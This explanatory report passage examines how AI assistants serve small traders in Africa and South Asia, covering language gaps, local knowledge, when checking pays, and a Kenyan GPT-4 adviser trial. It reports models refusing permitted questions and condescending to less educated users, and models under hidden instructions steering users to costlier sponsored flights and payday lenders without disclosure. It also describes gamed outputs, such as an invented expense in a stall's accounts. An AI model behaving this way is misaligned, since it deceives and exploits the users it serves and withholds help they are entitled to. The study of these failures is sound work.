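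Missing words can be the hardest errors to notice. Ashungafac and colleagues give the example of a speaker who says, mostly in Swahili, that the plaster work is 90% finished and that work on the inside walls should start this week. One system, Omnilingual, left out every mention of plaster but kept the rest, including the 90%, and the researchers describe the result as fluent, grammatical Swahili. Many product names are English words, so the same error could leave a stall's records with a quantity but no product name.

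Owners have a fair chance of noticing when a tool mishears them, because they know what they said. Cha sends back its interpretation of each sale, so Fortune Anyalebechi can catch a mistake if he reads it. Requests for advice are riskier, because a tool that mishears the question and answers without confirming it may give good advice about something slightly different.

Speaking English doesn't remove the problem. Ashungafac and colleagues cite an earlier test, Afrispeech-Dialog, in which speech recognition was over 10% worse for conversations in African-accented English than for those in native accents.

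Typed text works better, at least in the biggest languages. In the *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026), Google's Gemini 2.0 sorted texts by topic about as well in Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda and Amharic as in English. But sorting requires only the gist of a text, while a trader who wants a reply to a customer in Kinyarwanda needs the model to write the language well. Translation into African languages was the hardest of the seven tasks, and across all seven, every model did better in English than in the average African language. These were older models, so the current gap is probably smaller.

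Africa has more than 2,000 living languages, and most of them get much less attention than Swahili. *Sunflower* (Akera, Ouma and colleagues, 2025) reports that leading models perform well in the most common languages but inconsistently in the rest. The team, at Sunbird AI in Uganda, adapted Qwen 3, an open Chinese model, and achieved the best comprehension so far in most Ugandan languages.

The evidence for South Asia is less direct. *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages* (2026) found that none of the models it tested performed best in English, so the problem is not limited to English outperforming other languages. The gap between languages with a lot of training text and those with little was larger in non-Latin scripts. Hindi, Bengali and Tamil use such scripts, but the finding may not apply when people type Hindi or Bengali in Latin letters, as many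 do on their phones.

With newer models, the gap is smallest in typed Swahili and a few other large languages, and still wide in spoken Luganda, Yoruba and Igbo. The speech test didn't include Gemini 4, which may do better. Progress can be quick when a developer collects the right recordings. Sahara's error rate in Luganda fell from 90% to 44% between two versions.

### Local knowledge

A model can interpret a question correctly and still lack the fact needed to answer it. Language models learn facts from text, and learn them best when many pages repeat them. A market's stall fee may appear only on a notice at the council office, and perhaps nobody has written down this morning's wholesale price of onions. A model that lacks the fact can still produce a plausible figure.

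*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of research on rarely mentioned facts, reports that people in the Global South who ask about local entities often get answers that are invented or reflect a Western perspective. On BLEnD, a benchmark the survey covers, models answered questions about everyday life in the United States accurately but did worse on questions about Ethiopia asked in Amharic. This comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from missing local knowledge, because the models also handle Amharic less well.

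*Two Cities, One Reading List* (Whitehead, 2026) gives the example of two agency owners, one in Lagos and one in Paris, who ask an AI assistant which project management tool to use and get the same shortlist. The list might suit both of them, because companies sell this kind of software worldwide. But the same advice on where to buy gas cylinders or how to register a business couldn't be right in both cities. Each owner sees only one list, so neither can tell how much the assistant considered their location.

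An invented case shows what a wrong tax rate or licence fee from an AI tool could cost a trader, though this research doesn't measure how often such errors happen. Suppose a government taxes small firms on their sales and raised the rate last year from 1% to 3%, but most of the pages in the model's training data still give 1%. The example stall sells 20,000 shillings of goods a week, or 1,040,000 a year. The tool names the right tax and does the arithmetic correctly, but it uses the old rate and tells the owner to expect a bill of 10,400 shillings. The real bill is 31,200 shillings, and the 20,800 difference is almost seven weeks' profit.

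An owner who bought onions that morning would notice a wrong onion price at once, but could miss a wrong tax rate until the bill arrives. Web search can correct the tax rate if the tool uses it and the tax authority has published the new rate online. It helps much less with prices and suppliers that traders learn about by word of mouth.

### What the model infers about the user

Even when a model can answer a question correctly, it may not give every user the same answer. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, tested this with 817 questions about common misconceptions and 1,000 about science, all multiple choice and in English. Before each question they added a short biography of the user, varying the user's education, English proficiency and country. They compared the answers with those the models gave without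 a biography.

Researchers tested GPT-4, Claude Opus and a small Llama 3 model. On the misconception questions, all three were significantly less accurate for users with less education and for non-native English speakers. Accuracy dropped most for users in both groups. On the science questions, the effect was clear in Claude, weaker in Llama 3 and too small in GPT-4 to rule out chance.

A user's country mattered less than their education. Among highly educated users from the United States, Iran and China, Claude did worse for Iranians, while GPT-4 and Llama 3 performed about the same for all three groups. For less educated users, accuracy fell in most comparisons, whatever the country. Claude was also less accurate for women than for men on the misconception questions, which would matter in markets where most traders are women. The study included no African or South Asian country.

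Claude refused to answer almost 11% of questions from less educated, non-native speakers, compared with 3.61% when it was given no user biography. GPT-4 almost never refused. The researchers read the refusals and found condescending or mocking language in about 44% of Claude's replies to less educated users. Claude declined one technical question because it seemed to be outside "your life experiences in your small village". Claude answered the same questions correctly for other users.

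A refusal at least tells the user to look elsewhere, while a less accurate answer looks the same as any other.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that RLHF may be partly responsible. Raters who know little about a topic may prefer answers that agree with what they already believe, so a model could learn to give less accurate answers to people who seem less educated. They didn't test this explanation.

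These results come from 2024 models, which developers have since replaced several times. The set-up was also artificial. Language models wrote most of the biographies, which tended towards caricature, and few traders begin a chat with a biography. But some assistants now store details from earlier conversations, so a model may have a good deal of information about a user who never wrote one.

The closest recent test covers only the effect of a user's fluency in English. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, rewrote real requests for writing help at different levels of fluency and used the resulting 190,911 prompts to test 34 models that anyone can download. Response quality differed substantially between the least and most fluent prompts. The models didn't copy misspellings, but their answers reflected the vocabulary and style of the request. A trader with basic English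 who asks for a polite reminder to a customer may therefore get a correctly spelled message that is less polished than the one a fluent user would get. This is a problem because traders who struggle to write such messages have the most to gain from help.

Zhou's study shows that a gap related to fluency still exists in 2026, at least in downloadable models. It leaves open whether a user's education or country still affects the accuracy of the leading commercial models.

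### Sponsored answers

A model can also give a worse answer because somebody paid for it. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models as flight-booking assistants. Hidden instructions encouraged, but did not require, the models to favour certain airlines that paid the booking site a commission. When a user asked for a recommendation, the model had to choose between a cheap flight and a sponsored one that cost almost twice as much.

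Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of cases, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. In another test, the user asked for a particular flight and the models often brought up a sponsored alternative. When they did, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. They said nothing false about either flight, so checking the facts wouldn't have revealed the problem.

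Users who seemed poor did better than users who seemed rich. The models recommended the expensive flight to the poorer users 48.6% of the time and to the richer users 64.1% of the time. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) examined this more closely in GPT-3.5 by varying the user's wealth and the site's commission. Users with $500 got the sponsored recommendation 10% to 15% of the time, while users with $200,000 got it around 90% of the time. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% made little difference. The model seems to have responded mainly to whether the user could afford the ticket.

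Loans reverse that pattern, which might otherwise reassure a small trader. Wu and colleagues had a user in serious financial trouble ask for advice, and told the models to promote payday lenders, which make very expensive short-term loans, if this was necessary for the user's benefit. Every model they tested except Claude 4.5 Opus promoted the lenders at least 60% of the time. When Maier and colleagues repeated the test, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o did so in all 200 trials, and ten open models did so in 958 of 1,000. A trader who has run out of money for stock and needs to fill the stall by Monday is much more like this user than like someone choosing a flight.

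Maier and colleagues also found a simple defence for the flight case. They added a sentence asking the assistant to list every flight in a neutral table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one. Sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% in the open models and from 53% to zero in the two OpenAI models. Much of the effect may come from the instruction to choose on price, since that instruction without the table cut the rate to 2.4% in the open models. The user has to know to make either request. The table also works only if the assistant has information about the alternatives, and a supplier's own adviser may list only the supplier's products.

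There is no evidence that any tool for small traders sells recommendations in this way, but advertising has reached the general assistants that traders use. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* (October 2026) reports a total of 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers. In India, adults on the free plan and the low-cost Go plan see ads, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads To India* (2026). OpenAI says it labels ads and keeps them separate from the answers. A labelled ad is much easier to judge than the hidden instruction in Wu's experiment, and a trader can ignore the ad.

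Ads also benefit people who can't pay. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) argues that they help keep a free version of ChatGPT available. Without ads, a stallholder may have no assistant to use.

### Cheap models and falling prices

A provider that charges traders little or nothing has a good reason to use a cheap model, and the choice of model can greatly affect how a tool behaves. In Wu's tests, when GPT-3.5 brought up a sponsored flight, it left out the price 92% of the time, while several newer models almost never did. The cheating rates Gray Swan reported also varied widely by model. A trader is unlikely to notice if the provider switches to a cheaper one.

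The best reply to this worry is that strong models soon become cheap. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises work by the research group Epoch AI showing that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a model that got 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another model scored as well for 0.04 cents a question.

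Answering the example stall owner's ten questions a day, six days a week, would have cost a provider $18 a week at the first price and about 2.4 cents at the second. Questions about tomatoes probably need less computing than questions about PhD-level physics, so the real cost could be lower. At prices this low, a free service has little reason to keep using a model that was weak two years ago. In a year or two, traders could get for almost nothing what paying customers get today, and that delay may not matter much for bookkeeping.

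Roodman and Bye caution that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in the market. The price of a given level of performance falls by 66% a quarter at first and by 32% a quarter two years later, which is still very fast.

Language adds a small amount to the cost per trader, because providers pay by the token and the same text takes more tokens in most African languages than in English. *The African Language Tax* (2026) reports that one of OpenAI's systems for splitting text into tokens produces about 1.5 times as many for Swahili as for English, 1.9 for Yoruba and 7.4 for Amharic. Even at 7.4 times the price, the stall's questions would cost about 18 cents a week. That could still become a large expense for a free service with a million users, and the extra tokens also make answers slower. Google's Gemma 4 needs only about 2.5 times as many tokens for Amharic as for English, so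 much of the increase depends on how the developer splits the text.

Lower prices help less with the other problems. The five benchmarks in the full report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), cover maths, science and games of skill. A model could get cheaper on all of them without getting better at transcribing Luganda. Lower prices also won't add unpublished market fees to the training data, although cheaper computing does make it more affordable to search the web before answering.

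Even a stronger model may favour a sponsor over its users. Wu and colleagues found that larger Claude and Gemini models favoured users more than smaller ones did, while larger Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama models favoured the sponsor more. Telling a model to serve only the customer didn't always help, and with GPT-5.1 it mostly increased sponsored recommendations. A provider that wants to protect its users would have to test for this bias each time it changes the model.

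## When traders check an answer and when they accept it

A provider can test a model before releasing it, but a trader can only check its answers one at a time. Each check takes time and sometimes mobile data, so a trader would lose money by checking every answer. They would also lose money by never checking answers about large orders.

### When a check is worth making

A check pays when this holds:

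chance of an error × chance that the check finds it × loss avoided > cost of the check

Suppose the owner of the example stall asks a tool how many kilos of tomatoes to order for Saturday. The answer has a 5% chance of being badly wrong, and a wrong order would lose 600 shillings, a fifth of an average week's profit. Going through last month's sales and looking up the wholesale price would catch half of the bad answers, so the expected saving from checking is 0.05 × 0.5 × 600, or 15 shillings. The check would take twenty minutes of the owner's time, worth about 17 shillings, and use another 10 shillings of mobile data. Its total cost of about 27 shillings is more than the expected saving, so the owner does better to order without checking.

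Small changes to the example can reverse that result.

| Case | Chance of an error | Chance of finding it | Loss avoided (shillings) | Expected saving | Cost of the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stall, busy morning | 5% | 50% | 600 | 15 | 27 |
| One stall, quiet afternoon | 5% | 50% | 600 | 15 | 10 |
| One stall, gamed output | 5% | 10% | 600 | 3 | 27 |
| Buyer for fifty stalls | 5% | 50% | 30,000 | 750 | 27 |
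| Buyer for fifty stalls, gamed output | 5% | 10% | 30,000 | 150 | 27 |

On a quiet afternoon the owner's time costs almost nothing, so the only real cost of a check is the data, and checking is worth it. A buyer who orders for fifty stalls pays the same 27 shillings for a check but has fifty times as much at stake. Fifty separate owners given the same wrong answer would together lose as much as that buyer, but on a busy morning none of them would have a good reason to check on their own.

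If an owner skips the check on a busy morning and loses 600 shillings, the loss is bad luck rather than overreliance, because skipping the check was the better choice given what the owner could know at the time.

Gamed outputs make checks less likely to succeed. Counting the cash again would not reveal the invented transport expense in the vegetable stall's accounts. The owner would have to read through the entries and notice a journey nobody made, which takes longer than recounting the cash.

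To apply the rule, an owner also needs to know how often the tool is wrong. Owners can make a fair guess at the loss from a bad tomato order, but they probably have little idea of the tool's error rate. With a 5% error rate and a check that catches half the errors, finding one mistake would take forty checks on average and cost about 1,080 shillings. Most owners will go by their impression of the tool instead, and a modest error in that impression can change whether they check. If the true error rate were 10%, the busy-morning check would save 30 shillings and be just worth making.

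### What AI users say about checking

Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys surveyed 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria for *Alignment Debt* (2025), and 84.6% said they compared AI answers with an outside source. Google was the most common source (64.5%), followed by academic or official databases (24.1%) and Wikipedia (13.9%). Most people who checked used only one source.

Among users who complained of wrong answers, misinformation or missing sources, 91.5% said they checked answers, compared with 80.8% of other users. People may start checking after a tool gives them a bad answer, but people who check more will also find more to complain about. A single survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

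Users with slow or weak internet connections were slightly less likely to check, at 80.7% against 87.2%. The difference is small enough to be chance, but it fits the checking rule, since searching takes longer on a slow connection.

These figures probably overstate how much market traders check. Oyemike and colleagues recruited respondents through advertisements on X and Facebook and through university, professional and technology networks. About 95% were under 35, about 85% had been to university or college, and the two largest occupations were students and technology workers. The researchers also warn that people may describe themselves as more careful than they are.

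The survey question also makes the result look stronger than it is. Anyone who named an outside source counted as checking, whether they look up every answer or one in fifty, so the 84.6% is closer to the share of users who ever check. And a trader can use Google to confirm a tax rate, but not to confirm what a stall sold on Tuesday.

By contrast, a study of internet users in Indian cities and villages by FactShala, a media literacy programme, found that most respondents did not question where a message came from, and that they usually didn't look for other sources on the web. The study covered online information in general, not AI answers, but its respondents may be more like market traders than the young graduates in Nairobi and Lagos are.

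### What small firms check and what they refuse to hand over

*Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (Abdulhamid, Nyairo and colleagues, 2026) gives more detail about what people check and why. It draws on interviews with 27 people, 12 of them owners or founders, at 21 small and medium-sized businesses in Kenya and Nigeria. A team from Microsoft Research Africa held the interviews between July and October 2023, when ChatGPT was less than a year old.

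They used AI mostly for first drafts, and checked facts, figures and references before anything reached a client. One person never took statistics from ChatGPT and used Google and industry websites instead. A financial consultant gave the same prompt to three AI tools and compared the answers. A librarian at a law firm checked with the official gazette and the government printers whether Parliament had changed a law.

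The librarian's check is the strongest of these because changes in the law appear in the gazette. Three AI tools can give the same wrong answer if they were all trained on the same web pages showing last year's tax rate. Asking the same tool again can be even worse. When one of the lawyers questioned a tool's version of the creation story of the Meru, a Kenyan people, it gave a second version and then a third, and the lawyer had no way to tell which to believe.

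A sales manager at an importing firm clicked on the links that ChatGPT gave as sources and kept reaching pages that didn't exist, even when the answer seemed right. Tools that search the web have probably made dead links rarer since 2023, but working links can also mislead. In CNTI's *Where Information Comes From*, people interviewed in the United States and India largely assumed that a chatbot's answer matched the pages it linked to. A trader who assumes this has little reason to open the link.

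People kept some tasks for themselves. The research lead at a printing firm was happy for AI to look for patterns in the data but would "never allow it to make financial decisions" alone. The partner at the law firm would not rely on it for current law. The sales manager asked ChatGPT to draft emails but never gave it the firm's monthly sales figures, because they were confidential. A stallholder who kept sales figures from AI couldn't use it for bookkeeping.

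Others dropped a tool. The head of an outdoor recreation company stopped paying for one after a month because it handled local names and languages badly. This was easy to notice, since anyone from the area can hear when a voice mispronounces the name of a nearby hill.

Abdulhamid and colleagues found that people checked most carefully when a client might challenge the result. This is a problem for small traders because usually only the owner sees the answers that matter most to the business, such as a stall's weekly profit, so no outsider will question them.

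Whether checking is worthwhile also depends on how much time the tool saved. The financial consultant said that work which used to take two hours now took thirty or forty minutes, so twenty minutes of checking would still leave a saving of at least an hour. A stallholder who asks a quick question about stock may have saved only five minutes, and the same check would take four times as long as that.

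Several people also noticed that checking gets harder outside one's own field. A trainer in the power industry warned that users who ask about unfamiliar subjects "cannot review" the answer. A contractor in the same study was delighted that AI had made it possible to contribute to a proposal in an area where the firm had no deep experience. People who know little about a subject can benefit most from AI help, but they are also the least likely to find its mistakes.

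All the interviewees used AI for work at least three times a week. The team found them through LinkedIn, WhatsApp groups, professional associations and personal referrals, and interviewed them in English. Many were lawyers, consultants or technology staff, and their firms could have up to 249 employees. Their checks are a reasonable guide to what a capable small firm does when its reputation is at stake, but few stallholders have resources such as a librarian.

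### Trust and confident wording

An owner who doesn't know a tool's error rate has to decide how far to trust it. For *Because AI is 100% right and safe* (2022), Kapania, Siy and colleagues interviewed 32 people in India and surveyed 459 more. Of those surveyed, 79.2% were willing to accept AI decisions. The researchers define "AI authority" as an AI system's power to influence what people do without adequate evidence that the system is any good.

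High trust can be sensible if a tool is usually right. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) summarises a more worrying finding from Kapania's team, that users in India often treated AI judgements as correct and safe regardless of the stakes. Under the checking rule, a person facing a 5% chance of error should accept advice on one stall's tomatoes but check advice on fifty stalls' tomatoes. Someone who trusts both answers equally will skip the check that is worth 750 shillings. But the team did its research before ChatGPT came out, and several years of using chatbots may have made people more cautious.

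International comparisons suggest the same, although they are also old. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, used a late-2021 Ipsos poll of online adults. Respondents said whether they agreed with four statements, such as that AI products make their lives easier and that they trust companies using AI as much as other companies. Average agreement ranged from 37% in the least receptive country to 80% in the most receptive. Across 27 countries, people were more receptive where fewer had AI skills, even after the researchers adjusted for income, education and life expectancy.

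The same pattern appeared among individuals. Tully and colleagues tested about 1,000 Americans and found that those who scored lower on a quiz about AI were more willing to have AI rather than a person do a task. They were also more likely to see AI as magical and to feel awe at it. In another of the team's studies, people with lower scores rated AI as less capable and were more afraid of it, yet were more interested in using it.

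People can want to use AI without believing what it says, and none of these studies measured whether people accepted wrong answers. The studies do suggest that some keen users haven't judged the tool's accuracy at all. The findings also give providers a reason not to correct the impression that AI is magical. Tully and colleagues suggest that companies may do well to market AI to people who know less about it, but the American Marketing Association's *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025) cautions that selling AI as magic may lead customers to overestimate it.

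The wording of an answer also affects trust. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, gave bilingual participants difficult geography questions in English and in French, German or Japanese. Participants saw only the opening words of the AI's reply, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on it or look up the answer themselves. They couldn't see whether the answer was right, so the share who relied on a confident opening is in effect a false acceptance rate for confident answers.

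The team had separately used exam questions to test how often GPT-4o was wrong when it sounded certain. Multiplying the two rates gives a rough estimate of the chance that a confidently worded answer is wrong and the user relies on it.

| Language | Users who relied on confident wording | Confident GPT-4o answers that were wrong | Wrong and relied on |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66.3% | 11.3% | 7.5% |
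| French | 54.5% | 16.0% | 8.7% |
| German | 61.9% | 15.4% | 9.6% |
| Japanese | 78.9% | 14.9% | 11.7% |

The last column mixes exam questions with geography trivia, and GPT-4o is an old model, so the differences between languages are more useful than the exact figures. GPT-4o expressed doubt much more often in Japanese than in English. This didn't protect Japanese speakers, because they relied on answers that expressed doubt more in Japanese than in English. A phrase that makes an English reader stop and check may sound like ordinary politeness in another language. The study included no African or South Asian languages, so it doesn't show how a Swahili or Bengali speaker would interpret "I think".

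Many of the answers that traders get contain no such phrase. "Profit this week: 3,400 shillings" is a plain statement, and Rathi and colleagues note that people tend to rely on plain statements even more than on emphatic ones. Training may be one reason models express so little doubt. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) traces the overconfidence of English-language models to RLHF and finds that the people who rate answers are biased against uncertain wording.

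### Sums that traders check well

Many traders are very good at arithmetic when it looks like trade. In *Children's arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics*, Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025) studied 1,436 children who work in markets in Kolkata and Delhi. Nearly all of them did complex calculations well at work, and they were also good at invented market problems. But they struggled with the abstract symbols of school maths, as Shaastra's *Mind the math gap* reports.

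Schoolchildren who didn't work in markets were more accurate than the working children on simple abstract sums, but only 1% could solve a market problem that more than a third of the working children solved. Their written methods were slow, and they couldn't combine different operations. A school certificate is therefore a poor guide to whether someone will catch a wrong bill.

The study didn't include adult traders, but years of practice have probably made them at least as good with money as the participants. If a customer buys seven kilos of onions at 85 shillings a kilo and three kilos of tomatoes at 110, the bill is 925 shillings and the change from 1,000 is 75. If a tool gave the total as 985, an experienced trader would probably notice at once. A ten-second check costs about a seventh of a shilling of the trader's time, so almost every bill is worth checking.

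The same trader might accept a report that the stall's margin fell from 15% to 13% because percentages are closer to school maths. A tool could make its figures easier to check by setting them out as purchases and sales. For example, it could show that the owner bought 40 kilos at 60 shillings and sold 31 at 90, so is 390 shillings ahead with nine kilos left. Banerjee and colleagues didn't study AI tools, so it's a guess that this would help.

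Being good at arithmetic doesn't help a trader notice that a profit figure leaves out the rent, because every sum in the report can still be correct. A trader who pays rent monthly may not think of it when reading a weekly profit figure.

### Polite feedback

Traders who do find a fault may not report it. *“Yours is better!” Participant Response Bias in HCI* (Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2012) describes 450 interviews in Bangalore in which people compared two video clips on a phone. When respondents believed that the interviewer had developed one version, they were about 2.5 times as likely to prefer it as the other, even though the clips were identical. With a foreign interviewer who needed a translator, they were five times as likely to prefer it, which would be about 83 people in every 100.

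Respondents favoured the interviewer's clip even when the researchers had made it obviously worse. Presumably many saw the difference and chose to be kind. A field officer who asks traders whether they like the company's new bookkeeping tool could therefore hear a lot of praise for a tool that gets their accounts wrong. The people Microsoft's researchers interviewed may also have been polite, since Microsoft sells AI products and some of them used its chatbot.

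It isn't clear how far this applies to a thumbs-up in a chat, where no interviewer is watching. If traders give high ratings out of politeness to answers they know are wrong, a developer who trains on those ratings has the same problem as one whose users can't spot errors.

People can also favour a tool because it is new. In *Quantifying the Novelty Bias when Evaluating Interactive Prototypes*, Ma, Hiniker and Wobbrock (2026) found that labelling computer mice and keyboards as "new" changed people's preferences more than their performance, even among those comfortable with technology. Traders' stated preference for an updated assistant is therefore weak evidence that its answers have improved. It would be better to ask what they ordered last week on the tool's advice, and how much of it sold.

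### Rejecting good advice

A trader can also lose money by trusting a tool too little. Researchers have found for decades that people tend to prefer a human decision-maker to an algorithm, which is called algorithm aversion. Tully and colleagues point out that this aversion can lead people and companies to use AI less than they should.

People's willingness to use AI seems to depend on the task. In the final experiment by Tully and colleagues, people who knew less about AI were less willing to use it for tasks that don't seem to need human qualities such as emotion or a sense of humour, the reverse of the usual pattern. A trader who knows little about AI might welcome its advice on an angry customer but distrust it to add up the day's sales, even though the addition is probably safer to hand over.

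One bad experience can also put people off an AI tool. An associate at the Kenyan law firm lost confidence in one after a team exercise in which the law it quoted was full of warning signs. This was a good reason to stop using the tool for legal research, but not for polite reminders to clients who are late with their fees, because the lawyer can check a reminder by reading it.

The tomato order shows how much an owner can lose by ignoring every answer. Suppose a right answer earns the owner 200 shillings more than the order they would otherwise have placed, while a wrong one still loses 600. With a 5% error rate, following every answer without checking gains an average of 0.95 × 200 − 0.05 × 600, or 160 shillings an order, which an owner who ignores the tool gives up. Ignoring it makes sense only if it is wrong more than a quarter of the time. Owners in the Kenyan trial of a GPT-4 mentor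 faced a harder choice, because they had many different suggestions to follow or ignore.

Checking can also lead an owner to reject good advice, which the simple rule leaves out. Suppose the owner's twenty-minute check catches half of the wrong answers but also makes the owner reject one right answer in ten. Catching the errors saves 15 shillings an order, but rejecting the good advice costs 0.95 × 0.1 × 200, or 19 shillings, so the owner would be better off without this check even if it were free.

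A larger stake doesn't solve the problem, because it increases the savings and the losses in the same proportion. The buyer for fifty stalls would save 750 shillings and lose 950. But a larger stake does justify investigating further before rejecting an answer, and a phone call to a wholesaler might settle the matter. The sales manager who kept finding dead links did something similar, looking for real sources to support the answers instead of throwing them out.

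## Choosing which advice to follow: the Kenyan trial

Advice on a tomato order is a single answer, which the owner can follow or ignore. But a small trader who asks how to earn more usually gets several suggestions, and has the time and money to try only a few. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues studied this situation by offering an adviser built on GPT-4 to half of a group of small business owners in Kenya. On average, the adviser made no detectable difference to sales and profits. But owners whose businesses had been doing badly did worse with it, while those whose businesses had been doing well may have gained.

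### How the trial worked

From May 2023 the team advertised a short paid survey on Facebook, with help from the Busara Center, a Kenyan research organisation. The advertisement didn't mention AI, so it shouldn't have attracted people especially keen on AI. Respondents had to own a business, pass attention checks and complete three surveys before the trial began, and 640 did. About a quarter sold food, a fifth sold clothes and a fifth farmed. On average they made a weekly profit of about 5,100 shillings on sales of about 12,900.

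In August the team randomly gave 322 of the owners access to the adviser and sent the other 318 owners links to ILO business guides. The adviser worked through WhatsApp and was instructed to act as a mentor to Kenyan entrepreneurs with limited resources, avoid costly ideas and answer each question with three to five numbered suggestions. An owner could type a number to hear more about that suggestion. The team warned owners that the advice might be wrong or unhelpful, and encouraged them to think carefully about which parts to act on.

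The guides served as a placebo. People who receive any help may work a little harder or give researchers more cheerful answers, so both groups had to receive something. Earlier research suggested that the guides would have very little effect. Mehmood, for example, tested business training by text message in Kenya and found low engagement and no lasting effect.

The team then surveyed everyone four more times, finishing in early November, and 97% of the owners completed all four surveys. In each survey, the team asked for sales and profits over the past week and the past month, then combined the four figures into one index. Before the results were in, the team registered a plan to compare owners who started below the median on this index (low performers) with those who started above it (high performers).

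Average weekly profit rose in both groups. Among owners with the adviser, it rose 44%, from 4,831 shillings before the trial to 6,953 during it. In the control group, whose owners had the guides, it rose from 5,339 to 6,976 shillings, ending 23 shillings higher than in the adviser group. Without the control group, the whole 44% gain might have been credited to the adviser.

### What happened to sales and profits

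In the published version of the study, low performers did nearly 10% worse because of the adviser, and high performers "may have benefited by over 15%". The two effects differed by over 0.20 standard deviations. The example stall makes an average profit of 3,000 shillings a week, so a 10% loss would be 300 shillings, which is easy to miss among its normal ups and downs.

The February 2024 draft shows how uncertain the estimates were. The last column gives the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well.

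| Group | Estimated effect (standard deviations) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All owners | 0.05 | −0.06 to 0.16 |
| Low performers | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 |
| High performers | 0.19 | −0.02 to 0.38 |
| Gap between high and low performers | 0.27 | 0.06 to 0.48 |

The evidence of harm to low performers is stronger than the evidence of benefit to high performers. In the published appendix, Otis and colleagues corrected for having tested several effects at once. The low performers' loss and the gap between the groups were still significant at the 5% level (p = 0.02 for each), but the high performers' gain was not (p = 0.09). A gain of a few per cent across all owners would also fit the data, so the average result doesn't prove that the adviser was useless.

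The estimated effects shrank between drafts. In the first draft, from December 2023, high performers gained just over 20% and low performers lost roughly 10%. Two months later the estimates were just over 15% and about 8%. The gap between the two groups then fell from 0.27 standard deviations in 2024 to nearly 0.25 in a later preprint and over 0.20 in the published version. The pattern never reversed, but a reader who remembers only the first draft will overestimate the benefit to high performers.

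The strength of the result also depends on the choice of index. The team had planned four versions, two in plain shillings and two on a scale similar to a logarithm, which measures roughly proportional changes. In the revised 2024 draft, Otis and colleagues acknowledge that this second scale gave the weakest results. They argue that it is misleading here because it greatly exaggerates the difference between a business that earned nothing and one that earned a little. That is a good reason to prefer shillings, but the finding would be more convincing if it were equally clear on both scales.

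These averages also include the about 15% of owners with access who never messaged the adviser, so the effect on those who did was probably somewhat larger.

### Similar advice, different choices

At first, Otis and colleagues thought that low performers did worse because they asked about harder problems. In their February 2024 draft, they scored each question by whether it read more like it came from a business in serious trouble or from one with few problems. Low performers' questions read more like those of businesses in trouble, but the evidence for a difference was weak (p = 0.10). Later versions dropped this explanation.

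The published explanation is that the two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but acted on different parts of it. The median low performer sent nine messages and the median high performer eight. Both groups asked most often about new business ideas, farming and finance, and the median user in each received 15 suggestions. In the revised draft, the team also trained a classifier to guess an owner's group from the owner's questions. It was right 49.2% of the time, slightly worse than always guessing the larger group. When it used the advice instead, it was right 48.2% of the time. With only about 280 users, this method could miss a modest difference.

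Both groups acted on the advice they read. In the last three surveys, owners described the changes they had made to their businesses. A word in an owner's advice was 2.8 percentage points more likely to appear in that owner's description, after controlling for the words in the owner's questions.

High and low performers seem to have used the advice differently. Low performers with the adviser were about 12 points more likely to mention discounts or advertising than those with the guides. High performers with the adviser used about 20% more uncommon words, such as "detergent" and "headphones", which suggests they made changes specific to their businesses. They were also about 10 points more likely to mention the adviser, although the surveys never prompted them to. One high performer rented out gaming accessories in a cybercafe, and another found a different source of power for blackouts.

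However, the counts alone don't show that discounts caused the losses. Among owners with the guides, 55% of high performers mentioned discounts or advertising, compared with 41% of low performers. The adviser raised the low performers' share to about 53%, close to the high performers' share without it. Discounts could still explain the losses, because the same discount might help a busy shop and ruin a struggling one. The keyword search was also crude, looking for fragments such as "free", "offer" and "reduc", so it would have counted one owner's remark about reducing debts.

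A simple model, with invented numbers, shows how similar advice could produce such different results. Suppose the adviser gives the owner of the example stall 24 suggestions. Half would each add 150 shillings to weekly profit, half would each take 150 away, and the owner tries four. If a share *q* of the owner's choices are good ones, the weekly gain is:

4 × 150 × (2*q* − 1)

An owner who chooses well three times out of four gains 300 shillings a week, and one who picks at random breaks even on average. An owner who chooses badly three times out of four loses 300 shillings a week, about the proportion that low performers lost in the trial.

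In this model, low performers did worse than they would have by choosing at random, so the suggestions that appealed to them must have been worse than the typical one. Most of the suggestions may instead have been bad for a weak business, however its owner chose. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Real AI Divide Isn't Who Uses It Most* notes that firms in emerging markets often have fewer resources to absorb mistakes. An owner with almost no savings might lose money on a new product that a richer owner could have kept going until it paid off. The trial can't separate these explanations because the team didn't randomly assign owners to particular suggestions.

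### A milk seller's choices

The appendix includes a long conversation with a low performer who sold milk wholesale and retail. The supplier had raised its price, the seller had passed on the increase, and some customers had left. The adviser suggested explaining the increase openly, adding small extras such as a packet of sugar, reassuring customers about quality, asking for their patience, or offering more flexible prices.

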